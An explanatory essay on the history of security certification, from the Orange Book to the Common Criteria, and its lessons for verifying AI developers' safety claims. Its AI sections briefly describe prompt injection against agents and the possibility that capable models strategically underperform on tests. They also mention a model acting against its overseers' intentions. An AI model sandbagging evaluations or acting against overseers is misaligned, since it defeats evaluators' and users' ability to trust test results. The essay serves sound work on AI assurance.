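# What decades of security certification teach about verifying AI developers' safety claims

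## What a security certificate says and who stands behind it

A security certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a product, or the company behind it, meets a published set of security requirements. A certification scheme is the set of rules under which the outside body tests or audits the product or company and issues the certificate. Governments, laboratories and audit firms have issued security certificates for computer products since the 1980s. The first certificates for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human supervision, appeared in 2025 and 2026.

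### The problem that certification answers

Buyers often cannot tell a good product from a bad one, so they will not pay extra for quality. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) worked out the consequences using the example of used cars. Owners learn from driving a car whether it is sound or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so both sorts sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a sound car, who keeps it. The average car for sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

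Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop trade entirely. Car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 3x/2, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. An average car on offer is therefore worth 3/2 × p/2, or 3p/4, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This happens at every price, so no one buys anything. If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, all N cars would be sold, for a total gain of N/2.

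Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name gives disappointed customers a way to punish the seller. Licences and diplomas certify skill, but in discussing schooling he adds that the certifier must itself be credible.

The security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) writes in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook, that security has been a lemons market for generations. He cites an 1853 book on locksmithing whose author defended publishing trade secrets because burglars already knew them and only customers did not. He writes that large technology companies may now employ enough specialists to assess a professional security product, but banks do not. Buyers also learn less from using a security product than from driving a car. A lemon breaks down within months, while a weak firewall can run for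 years without trouble if nobody attacks it.

Another difference from the car market is that Akerlof's seller knows the quality of the car, whereas a software vendor may be unaware of the flaws in its own product. In that case, an outside examiner has to find the flaws as well as report them. This applies quite strongly to AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that these developers have limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. They also expect adverse selection, the economists' term for Akerlof's spiral, because careful developers bear higher safety costs while less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply.

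### One product on its way to a certificate

Suppose a manufacturer makes a payment terminal, the device into which shoppers type their PINs, and banks will only accept terminals with a security certificate. The manufacturer requests and pays for an evaluation, which makes it the sponsor. *Terms and Definitions*, from the certification body TrustCB, defines the sponsor as the party that pays for the process and receives the right to use the certificate, and adds that the sponsor is typically also the developer. The manufacturer writes a security target, a statement of what it claims this terminal does, such as detecting any attempt to fit a device that records PINs. It may take the claims from a protection profile, a published set of security requirements and tests for a class of products.

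Next the manufacturer hires a laboratory to test the terminal against the security target. Under Common Criteria, a widely used international scheme, the manufacturer can address the laboratory's findings while the evaluation is still running, as CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* explains. A terminal that had a flaw when testing began can therefore receive a clean report, which is a good outcome if the repair is sound. The laboratory examines one version of the terminal, intended for one kind of use. The certificate's scope is the set of parts, versions, settings and threats it covers. If the manufacturer rewrites the software a year later, the certificate still applies to the old version until the changed product goes through a new evaluation, called recertification.

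The laboratory sends its report to a certification body, which decides whether to issue the certificate. At TrustCB, a certifier reviews each of the laboratory's verdicts and either endorses or queries it. TrustCB begins this review once the sponsor has paid or committed to pay, so the manufacturer's money supports both the reviewer and the laboratory. In other schemes, a government agency reviews the verdicts.

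Someone must also check that laboratories and certification bodies are competent, and accreditation is the formal recognition that they are. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the hierarchy. An accreditation body assesses laboratories against one international standard and certification bodies against another. It declares its own compliance with a third. Staff of similar organisations may assess it, but the hierarchy has no authority above it.

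The certificate the manufacturer receives has a fairly narrow meaning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Common Criteria*, describes it as formal recognition that a developer's claims about a product's security features are valid and independently tested. The certificate covers only the claims in the security target. It does not cover a danger that the manufacturer left out of that document and that no protection profile required it to include.

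The banks, shops and shoppers who use the terminal are the relying parties, meaning that they act on the certificate and bear the loss, though not equally, if it is wrong. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) found that customers frequently take the blame when fraud occurs in a payment system. Banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that their systems were sound, often without disclosing the reports, which left the customer's experts with nothing to examine. The shopper in this example did not choose or pay the laboratory and cannot read its report.

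The manufacturer has a reason to choose a laboratory that asks few questions. Review by the certification body and the threat of losing a licence are checks on this, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business. Anderson argues that systems often fail because one party pays for protection while another carries the risk. Outside evaluation was supposed to correct that, but in his view it became a way to avoid liability, especially in government and banking. An organisation that had bought an evaluated product could point to the evaluation when something went wrong.

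Insurers can also run the testing laboratory. American insurers, alarmed at the risk of fire from electric light bulbs, set up a joint one in 1894. It became Underwriters' Laboratories and began approving security products in 1913. Insurers pay for much of the damage from fires and burglaries, so they lose money when their laboratory approves a bad lock. Anderson notes that the incentives still only partly match, because such laboratories earn much of their income from testing fees.

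The Ingenico i3300 payment terminal shows what can happen when one of the roles is missing. It was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues showed that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and their request for the report was refused. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had done the evaluation but no certification body had reviewed the result. APACS, the British banks' trade body, ran this arrangement and called the terminals "evaluated" instead of "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would have noticed.

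### Three distinctions

To certify a product, a laboratory determines the characteristics of the product itself, whereas to certify a company, an auditor examines its records, policies and procedures and then checks whether staff carry them out. Carnahan and Phelps call this second kind management system certification. The best-known example in security is ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages the security of its information. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company runs a system for managing risk. The company may still sell a terminal with a security flaw, and a disorderly company may make a secure one.

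It also matters whether a statement describes what a product does or how thoroughly someone examined it. The testing laboratory Secura explains in *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* that Common Criteria keeps two lists: functional requirements for the product's security features, and assurance requirements for the work of the evaluation. An assurance level is a grade on the second list. A high grade means that the evaluators examined the claims closely, though the claims themselves may be modest. The effort can vary widely. Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks when they helped to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses. By Anderson's account, the US Food and Drug Administration has about half a day of engineering effort for each medical device such as an infusion pump, and its engineers work from paperwork without the device in front of them.

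A product can also meet a written requirement without being able to resist an attacker. Anderson writes that around 2000, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to withstand ten minutes of picking but set no requirement for bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat, so a lock that still met the requirement could be opened in seconds. Some German insurers' laboratories have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American ones appear reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said on Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that standards and testing should take organisations "80, 90% of the way", and that they should then attend to whatever they know to be important, even if no assessment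 covers it.

### What AI developers claim

The terminal does one job, whereas an AI agent might read a company's email, look up an invoice and pay it. The damage an agent can do depends on its model and on the tools and permissions its owner has given it. People who build on, insure or regulate such systems rely largely on what developers tell them. A safety claim is a developer's checkable statement about an AI system or the developer's own practices, and an assessor is the outside party that examines it. These claims fall into four kinds, and the reports that the developer Anthropic published with its models in 2026 contain examples of each.

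Some claims concern what a model can do. Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5.1 remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers in AI research and development, and that tests by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. This resembles a product claim, because an assessor can test a particular version of the model. But the developer is claiming that the model cannot do something, unlike the maker of a terminal, who claims that the device does something. If the model performs poorly in a test, that may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may come to perform below their ability for strategic reasons.

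Of the safety claims AI developers make, claims that a safeguard works are most like traditional security claims, because they involve an attacker. One attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That result compares models on a fixed test and doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to succeed. Anthropic (2026) also explained that Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, and it applied its general finding about attacks on agents to Fable 5 "by extension". A certification body would have to decide whether to accept that step or ask for a separate test.

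How a model tends to behave is harder to examine. Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from Fable 5.1 acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it as "low rather than very low", and explained that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. This is again a claim about a product, but it extends to situations that nobody has tried, and the choice between "low" and "very low" is partly a matter of judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match a later section of the same report. An outsider could have spotted the mismatch by reading the report, but an assessor would need the underlying evidence to determine which rating was right.

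The remaining claims are about whether the company followed its own procedures. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it had tested the model's overall level of risk in several areas as its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, prescribe. This is a company claim because testing the finished model can't show whether it is true. The assessor has to see records and talk to staff, as an ISO 27001 auditor would. A buyer deciding whether to deploy an agent may well need both sorts of evidence, and the two have come from different schemes with different practices and weaknesses.

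It is unclear whether certification can supply that evidence, and experience with ordinary computers is mixed. The cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, writes that security standards enforced by testing are still the closest thing to an answer anyone has found, but "at best a partial success". Anderson is harsher about Common Criteria, calling its world moribund. Baker's essay is one of eight case studies that Microsoft commissioned on testing in other fields, from aviation to pharmaceuticals. The experts in all eight agreed that a testing regime's early design choices matter a great deal because they are hard to undo. In computer security, the US government made the earliest of those choices when several users began to share a machine that held some secret data.

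## 1967–1999: The US government tests operating systems itself

For years US defence agencies protected classified data by locking the computer in a vault and running one job at a time. By the late 1960s they were moving to machines that many people used at once from remote terminals, and locking the room could not stop one user from accessing another's data. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, flew mostly unclassified flights but sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. It wanted to handle both on one mainframe, which staff without security clearance would also use.

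From 1967 to 1969, a Pentagon task force met under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The Ware Report concluded that nobody could build such a system with the technology of the day, and that ordinary commercial operating systems probably lacked the protection required. Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that this in effect meant that the Airlift Command could not have the system it needed. He took part in much of the work he describes, first as a researcher for the Air Force and later as a reviewer of the Orange Book criteria.

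Attempts to break into existing systems supported Ware's conclusion. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that a new team of testers could usually get into a system within a couple of weeks, even after the vendor had fixed every flaw that earlier teams had found. The fixes often introduced new flaws. A team's failure to get in showed only that it had run out of time or ideas.

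A panel advising the Air Force therefore looked for a design that people could check completely. Its 1972 report is known as the Anderson report after James P. Anderson, who should not be confused with the textbook author Ross Anderson. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to read or change data against a security policy. The monitor had to meet three requirements:

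- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access to data goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program could alter the monitor, the monitor's checks would be worthless. A program that could bypass the monitor would have to be trusted as much as the monitor. If the monitor was too large to examine, nobody could know whether programs could alter or bypass it.

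### From building secure systems to grading commercial ones

The panel assumed that the government would specify secure computers and contractors would build them. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report did not discuss the commercial industry, for which the government was only one customer. The Air Force tried to follow the plan by rebuilding Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind, around a reference monitor. Funding collapsed in 1976, while the work was still at an early stage. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for several more prototypes, mostly from research contractors with no commercial computers to sell.

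In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build commercial products to meet them, and government staff would grade the results. Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change, but cost was certainly a concern. Schaefer writes that special-purpose military computers became harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the people who understood the systems moved on. Ross Anderson, in *Assurance and Sustainability*, adds that the Pentagon blamed high prices on the small market for secure computers and hoped that standards would enlarge it. Vendors also objected less to grading than to building to government specifications. But the plan would work only if commercial customers wanted roughly the same security as the military.

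### The Orange Book

In 1981 the Pentagon created what became the National Computer Security Center, inside the National Security Agency (NSA). In August 1983 the Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. One proposal would have let developers pick requirements from a menu to suit each application. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued that purchasing officers were not qualified to compare technical designs and needed a single ordered scale. The Orange Book used such a scale, in which each class included all the requirements of the class below it.

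The scale relied on two kinds of access control. Discretionary control lets users decide who may read their files. The system enforces mandatory control by comparing a label on the data with the user's clearance, and users cannot override the result. Mandatory control also stops a program that has read secret data from copying that data into a file that people with a lower clearance can open.

| Class | What it added | Example in the 1982 draft |
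|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the class for products that met no higher one | None |
| C1 | Discretionary control | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability, with a record of security-relevant actions | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | A formal security policy, mandatory control over the whole system and a search for covert channels | Multics as modified for the Air Force |
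| B3 | A reference monitor meeting the three requirements | The redesigned Multics, which nobody had finished |
| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design, with no new features | SCOMP, a small Honeywell system, and other prototypes |

A covert channel is a way of leaking data without opening a forbidden file. For example, a program that can read secrets might fill and empty the disk in a pattern, and a second program could decode the pattern by watching the amount of free space.

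Each class thus combined security features with a depth of examination. This made grades easy to compare, but it limited what a vendor could get credit for. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) pointed out that the scale concentrated on keeping data secret. Many companies cared more about preventing improper changes to business records, but a vendor that added this protection would get no credit for it.

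### How government evaluators worked

A vendor applied to the NSA with a technical description of its product and an account of the likely market. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), the Center decided whether to accept a product based partly on its usefulness to the federal government and on whether staff were available. Evaluators first studied the design on paper and gave it a provisional class, and a review board checked that they were applying the criteria consistently. Once the vendor had stopped changing the product, the evaluators tested it and, if the class required it, tried to break in. The Center then added the product to a public list and published a report so buyers could read how it had earned its class.

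The evaluators were NSA employees and staff of a few research organisations under federal contract. According to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1996), the programme charged no fee, though vendors could spend heavily on documents, training for the evaluators and improvements to the product. Taxpayers paid the rest. The NSA acted as both laboratory and certification body on behalf of the government departments that would rely on the result. It was the only laboratory, so vendors could not look for a more lenient one.

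The arrangement gave evaluators a reason to be careful but little reason to be quick. By 1990 the Center was completing about five evaluations a year. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1991 report, quotes one of the Center's staff as saying, "We don't speed things up." Many evaluators had little experience of building or analysing complex systems, which slowed them further. In 1996 the programme expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year after the vendor had passed a preliminary review. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* gives a figure of two or three years.

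By the time an evaluation ended, the vendor was often selling a later version. The Center responded with a simplified recertification for the lower classes. The vendor's own analyst examined each change, and a government review board decided whether the new version could keep the grade. Schaefer, the Center's former chief scientist, says that in his time there the staff never agreed on how to extend the process to classes B2 and above.

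### Arguments over what the criteria meant

The first results, in 1984, surprised vendors. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF as an example of class C2, but RACF received only C1. Lipner recalls that discussion centred on remnants of deleted files, which RACF did not keep out of new files because IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, says the problem was that customers could switch off the record of users' actions to improve performance. Either way, IBM had put speed ahead of a C2 requirement. ACF2, a competing product, received C2 at about the same time.

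Other disputes came from the wording. In 1985 the Center opened an online forum where evaluators and vendors could discuss the criteria, and by 2000 it held more than 2,500 entries. One dispute was about whether the login and record-keeping rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could touch the hardware. An entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, says that he and his co-authors often disagreed about what their own words meant.

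The Center began issuing official interpretations, which evaluators treated much like case law. Each could take anywhere from weeks to years, and a vendor that guessed wrong in the meantime might have to redesign its product. According to Schaefer, the interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a tendency people at the time called "criteria creep". Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

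The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on far more. They reasonably argued that they could not judge a system they did not understand, and vendors' own records were often patchy or out of date. Vendors responded by hiring people to write documents for the evaluators, but Lipner reports that the developers did not use these documents to build the product. The documents may have helped the evaluators understand the product, but they did little to make it more secure.

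### "C2 by '92"

The Center's staff had expected vendors to pass C2 quickly and then move on to higher levels. They nicknamed B1 "training wheels" because they thought the interesting work would be at B2 and above. Lipner counts 12 completed evaluations at C2 and three products at B1 by 1990. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher by then.

The government then concentrated on increasing demand for the lower class, C2. A July 1987 directive from a federal committee gave agencies and their contractors until 1992 to install C2 controls on shared computers holding classified or sensitive data. The slogan was "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations completed each year, across all classes, rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994, then fell to three in 1998. Lipner takes these figures as a sign that the policy worked, although some vendors had several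 versions of one product evaluated, which inflates the count. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so agencies could hardly avoid buying an evaluated one.

But agencies applied the policy inconsistently. The National Academies committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989. Thirteen called for compliance with government security standards, and five had no security requirement. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product on sale met it.

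### Why the higher classes died out

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave away a version of the Xenix operating system that it had built to meet B2. Pursuing a high grade also took a lot of labour. *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013) reports that LOCK, a system designed to meet A1, took 211,000 hours. The NSA used a mail filter built on LOCK, but nobody completed LOCK's A1 evaluation.

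Companies had little use for mandatory controls. Their security officers spent most of their time on employees who misused their legitimate access, for example by trying to sell company data to a competitor or by reducing customers' bills for a fee. The National Academies committee found that these officers wanted better records of what people did. Even military purchasing could work against the high classes. Schaefer describes a purchasing officer who rejected a B2 requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it.

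Export rules probably discouraged vendors further. Vendors earned about half of their revenue abroad, and any product that could be rated B3 or above needed government approval for each foreign sale. The government had granted every such application in the previous three years, but vendors still faced delay and uncertainty.

Slow evaluation also did harm. The database company Sybase began work on a B1 product in 1985 and released it in 1990, before the Center had finished its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted the product anyway. Evaluations fell behind the way people used computers, too. The National Research Council noted that none of the rated computers included network software in the evaluated version, so connecting one to a network formally voided its rating. But delay can't be the main reason that the high classes failed. Vendors put up with it at C2, where they had customers,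 and the Council's committee found that a lack of rated products had not noticeably hurt any vendor's sales.

The security model itself was a more basic problem. In the late 1960s, Pentagon users of a system called ADEPT-50 created files they could not reopen, because the system gave each new file the combined restrictions of everything the user had opened in that session. Later, the Naval Research Laboratory tested a military message system built on the mathematical model behind mandatory control and found the system almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee.

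By informal accounts, mandatory control worked at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearance wrote models and analysts ran them on Top Secret data. Email between people with different clearances was much harder to fit into the rules. Weak demand was therefore partly a sensible response to awkward products. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product from the evaluated list.

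### What the effort achieved

The Orange Book's C2 rating may have helped make individual logins, file permissions and records of users' actions standard in operating systems. Most major vendors sought the rating, but Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added these controls anyway. Customers with shared computers had their own reasons to want them, and the access-control products RACF and ACF2 were on sale before the Orange Book came out. Overall, Lipner judges that the Orange Book's costs outweighed its benefits. The Common Criteria replaced it at the end of the 1990s, and in 2014 the US scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems.

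Schaefer is more sympathetic. He still thinks a short, fixed scale was right, and notes that the evaluations of Multics and SCOMP found real technical problems, which the vendors then corrected. He puts much of the blame on a shortage of experienced evaluators and on careless definitions.

The criteria worked best where they described products that already existed. C2 was close to what vendors were selling. The model for B3 was a cancelled project, and most of the examples for A1 were unfinished prototypes. SCOMP showed that a vendor could meet A1, but no one had shown that ordinary users could work with such a system or that enough customers would pay for it. The published version dropped the examples, so evaluators had to interpret abstract wording without a real product to compare it with. Testing the final text on those examples would have revealed faults in it. According to Schaefer,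 one of the A1 candidates, a secure version of IBM's VM/370, would have received a D because it could not distinguish individual users within each virtual machine.

The first criteria for AI agents will probably contain the same kind of mistake, because the field is so new, so they will need trials on real products and a process for revising them afterwards. From August 1983 the Center's managers refused to change their criteria, even though evaluators were already finding faults in them. The managers feared that changes would delay the criteria's adoption as a Pentagon standard, which came in December 1985. Schaefer had to defend the criteria in meetings across the Pentagon while knowing they were flawed, which he later called "a painful and bitter pill".

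## 1990–2009: Commercial laboratories and protection profiles

In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Ross Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that European governments wanted to help their defence contractors compete with American suppliers. Under the Orange Book, government staff had tested products at public expense for government buyers. Under ITSEC, the vendor instead chose and paid a commercial laboratory licensed by the government.

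Commercial laboratories could hire more people when demand rose, and they had a reason to finish on time. But Anderson calls the change "pernicious" because vendors began to shop around for the easiest, cheapest or fastest laboratory.

ITSEC graded a product's features separately from the depth of the examination. Vendors listed their own claims in a security target, so they could get credit for protection that the Orange Book did not cover. But they could also choose claims that were easy to meet.

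As military budgets fell after the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with a single one, the Common Criteria. They did most of the work in 1994 and 1995 and kept the European arrangement, in which vendors pay the laboratories. In 1997 the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which became the American certification body. In the late 1990s, Caplan and Stuart's *Common Criteria Evaluations in the US* still told American developers that evaluation by commercial laboratories was a new concept in the United States.

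### Mutual recognition

In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed to accept one another's certificates up to the fourth of the scheme's seven assurance levels. A vendor could then pay for one evaluation and sell the product to all five governments. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 member countries, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Nine issued certificates and the other 13 only accepted them.

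Mutual recognition saved repeated work, but it also meant that buyers in every member country relied on the least careful laboratory in any of them. If a government kept its own laboratories strict, they might lose business to a neighbour's laboratories without providing much protection, because the government's agencies would still buy products the neighbour had certified.

### How Windows 2000 got its certificate

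From July 2002, a US policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for systems that handled classified information or intelligence work. That October, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate.

An evaluation normally starts from a written description of the security problem. It lists threats, such as an attacker who plants errors in a product's set-up data, and assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that the operators behave properly. It also lists objectives for the product, such as withstanding repeated attempts to feed it bad data. Tables show which objectives counter each threat, and which threats or assumptions make each objective necessary. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the threats, because the customer has to handle any danger that the writer rules out by assumption.

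A protection profile sets out such a description for a whole class of products, together with the security features they need and the assurance level at which a laboratory should examine them. It leaves the design to the vendor, so that buyers can compare different products. Anyone could write a profile and have a laboratory of their choice evaluate it. Profiles appeared for smart cards, voting machines and the transponders that record when someone empties a waste bin. Anderson found that their quality varied widely. A 1999 profile for cash machines states that it deliberately omits any security policy. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national scheme, knew of no certified product that had used this profile.

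Microsoft chose the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the NSA had written for general-purpose operating systems. The profile carried over the requirements of the Orange Book's class C2. The NSA listed no explicit threats in it and instead derived the objectives from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may reach only the information they need, and they must answer for their actions.

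Microsoft then applied the profile to its own product in a security target. It added some functions and sought assurance level 4, although the profile required only level 3. The evaluation covered one exact version of the software. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies that version as Windows 2000 with its third bundle of updates and one further patch.

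Next the laboratory, run by the contractor SAIC, compared the product and its documents with the security target. Under the NSA's profile, this meant studying the design, the manuals and the vendor's control over software changes, repeating some of the vendor's tests, and running new ones. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin.

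The laboratory's detailed report stayed confidential. NIAP's reviewers checked the laboratory's work and published a summary, *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). According to the summary, the product met level 4 and an extra requirement for a systematic way of fixing reported flaws. NIAP added that the report was "not an endorsement" and came with no warranty.

### What the Windows certificate meant

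The NSA had written its profile for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It warned readers not to apply the profile where hostile, well-funded attackers might try hard to breach security. It also assumed that the computers were kept on controlled premises, that administrators were competent and honest, and that users cooperated. Any other system the product communicated with had to be under the same management and follow the same security policy, which excluded most of the internet.

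So an agency with a well-run private network could reasonably expect this version of Windows to control access to files and record what people did. The certificate gave it no reason to expect Windows to withstand a skilled intruder or a worm from outside the network. Raising the assurance level from 3 to 4 did not change this.

Customers could easily have missed the difference. Microsoft's press release (2002) described SAIC's testing as "rigorous and exhaustive" and presented the certificate as a milestone in the company's plan to make computing trustworthy. Readers would have had to open the profile to learn that it assumed friendly users. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) more accurately called the operating system "securable" and said the certificate did not mean it was secure.

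Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of the Common Criteria, thought the descriptions of its assurance levels had suffered from "grade inflation". In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) wrote that the people behind the scheme modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because they worried that vendors would see assurance as impossibly difficult. He also thought they wanted vendors to get used to evaluation before the requirements became harder, which gave them a reason to let products pass.

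The certificate also stayed valid long after the evidence behind it was out of date. *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, an entry in the sec-certs database of certificates, lists it as valid until September 2012, although Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for Windows 2000 in July 2010.

An AI agent could get a similar certificate. If a protection profile stated the assumption that every web page and message the agent reads comes from a trusted source, it would leave out prompt injection. A laboratory could then examine the agent in depth and award a high assurance level without testing it against the attack its users have most reason to fear.

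### Assurance levels, costs and delays

The seven grades in the Common Criteria are called Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. The table gives GAO's description of each level and the number of products at that level. The counts come from a list of 186 products validated by the American scheme, in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). A formal design is written in mathematical terms.

| Level | What the evaluation involved | Products |
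|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification and a check of the user guidance, for products that face no serious threat | 5 |
| EAL2 | An examination of the product's structure, giving low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Checks on some of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor had looked for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| EAL4 | An examination of methods and design, with an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | 53 |
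| EAL5 | A partly formal design, and a search showing resistance to attackers of moderate ability | 3 |
| EAL6 | A partly formal design that evaluators had verified, and resistance to highly capable attackers | 0 |
| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | 2 |

Nearly half of the products were certified at EAL2, and only five were certified above EAL4. Other countries automatically recognized certificates only up to EAL4, and in the United States only the NSA could test the parts of a product that went beyond that level.

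The available figures for cost and time do not agree well. Young's university lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, give $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. GAO plotted laboratories' data for EAL2 to EAL4 on scales that ended at $350,000 and 25 months. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports an estimate of $250,000 and two years for a typical evaluation. The laboratories' figures probably left out the vendor's own work on documents, which may explain part of the gap. Laboratories also counted time from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate.

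These delays affected buyers. Of the 24 federal agencies GAO surveyed, 18 had bought evaluated products, and ten of those complained that the listed products were not the latest versions. A vendor could ask NIAP to review only the changes in a new version, but it had to join a separate programme to do so. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at the security company Symantec, told Route Fifty that buyers often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one.

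### What the laboratories found

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory reported flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited credited evaluation with improving how they developed software.

Other people who worked with the scheme saw little value in it. Higaki described Symantec as "just going through the motions". Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty: "You are not testing the product at all. You are testing the paperwork." He was exaggerating, because even EAL1 included independent tests of the product. But in evaluations at the common levels, laboratories spent much of their effort on documents and looked only for obvious vulnerabilities. Shapiro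 added that even at the higher levels, evaluators compared the code with its specification but did not have to search it for bugs.

Nobody had the data to settle the argument. GAO's favourable evidence came from the officials who ran the scheme, the laboratories that sold evaluations and the vendors that held certificates. NIAP had never collected figures on flaws and fixes, because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the vendors. An average of two or three fixes also does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the laboratory missed. Instead of repairing a flaw the laboratory found, a vendor could sometimes remove the faulty feature from the evaluation and still sell it as part of the product.

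GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, which would not expose any vendor's secrets, and the Defense Department agreed. By then the scheme had been running for years. A new scheme for AI agents could require such reporting from the start, as a condition of every laboratory's licence.

### When does a vendor choose a strict laboratory?

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, worked out when a vendor that picks its own examiner will choose the most lenient one and when it will not. Their model covers anyone who needs to convince others of an idea's worth, such as a researcher with a paper to publish or the sponsor of a technical standard.

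Their model has three stages. The sponsor picks a certifier, knowing that some care more about sponsors' interests and others more about the quality users receive. The certifier then studies the offering and gives its verdict. Finally, users decide whether to adopt the offering, taking into account how friendly the certifier is to sponsors. The sponsor can also win users over with concessions, such as cheaper licences.

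An example with invented numbers shows how buyers' knowledge of a laboratory's strictness restrains the vendor. Suppose a product may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows its worth before the test. If a laboratory passes every product worth more than t, the average product that passes is worth (100 + t)/2. If buying and installing the product costs 60, buyers will accept the certificate only if t is at least 20. The vendor wants the best chance of passing, so it picks a laboratory with a threshold of exactly 20. If the cost is 80, the threshold has to be at least 60, and the vendor must go to a stricter laboratory, where its chance of passing falls from 80% to 40%.

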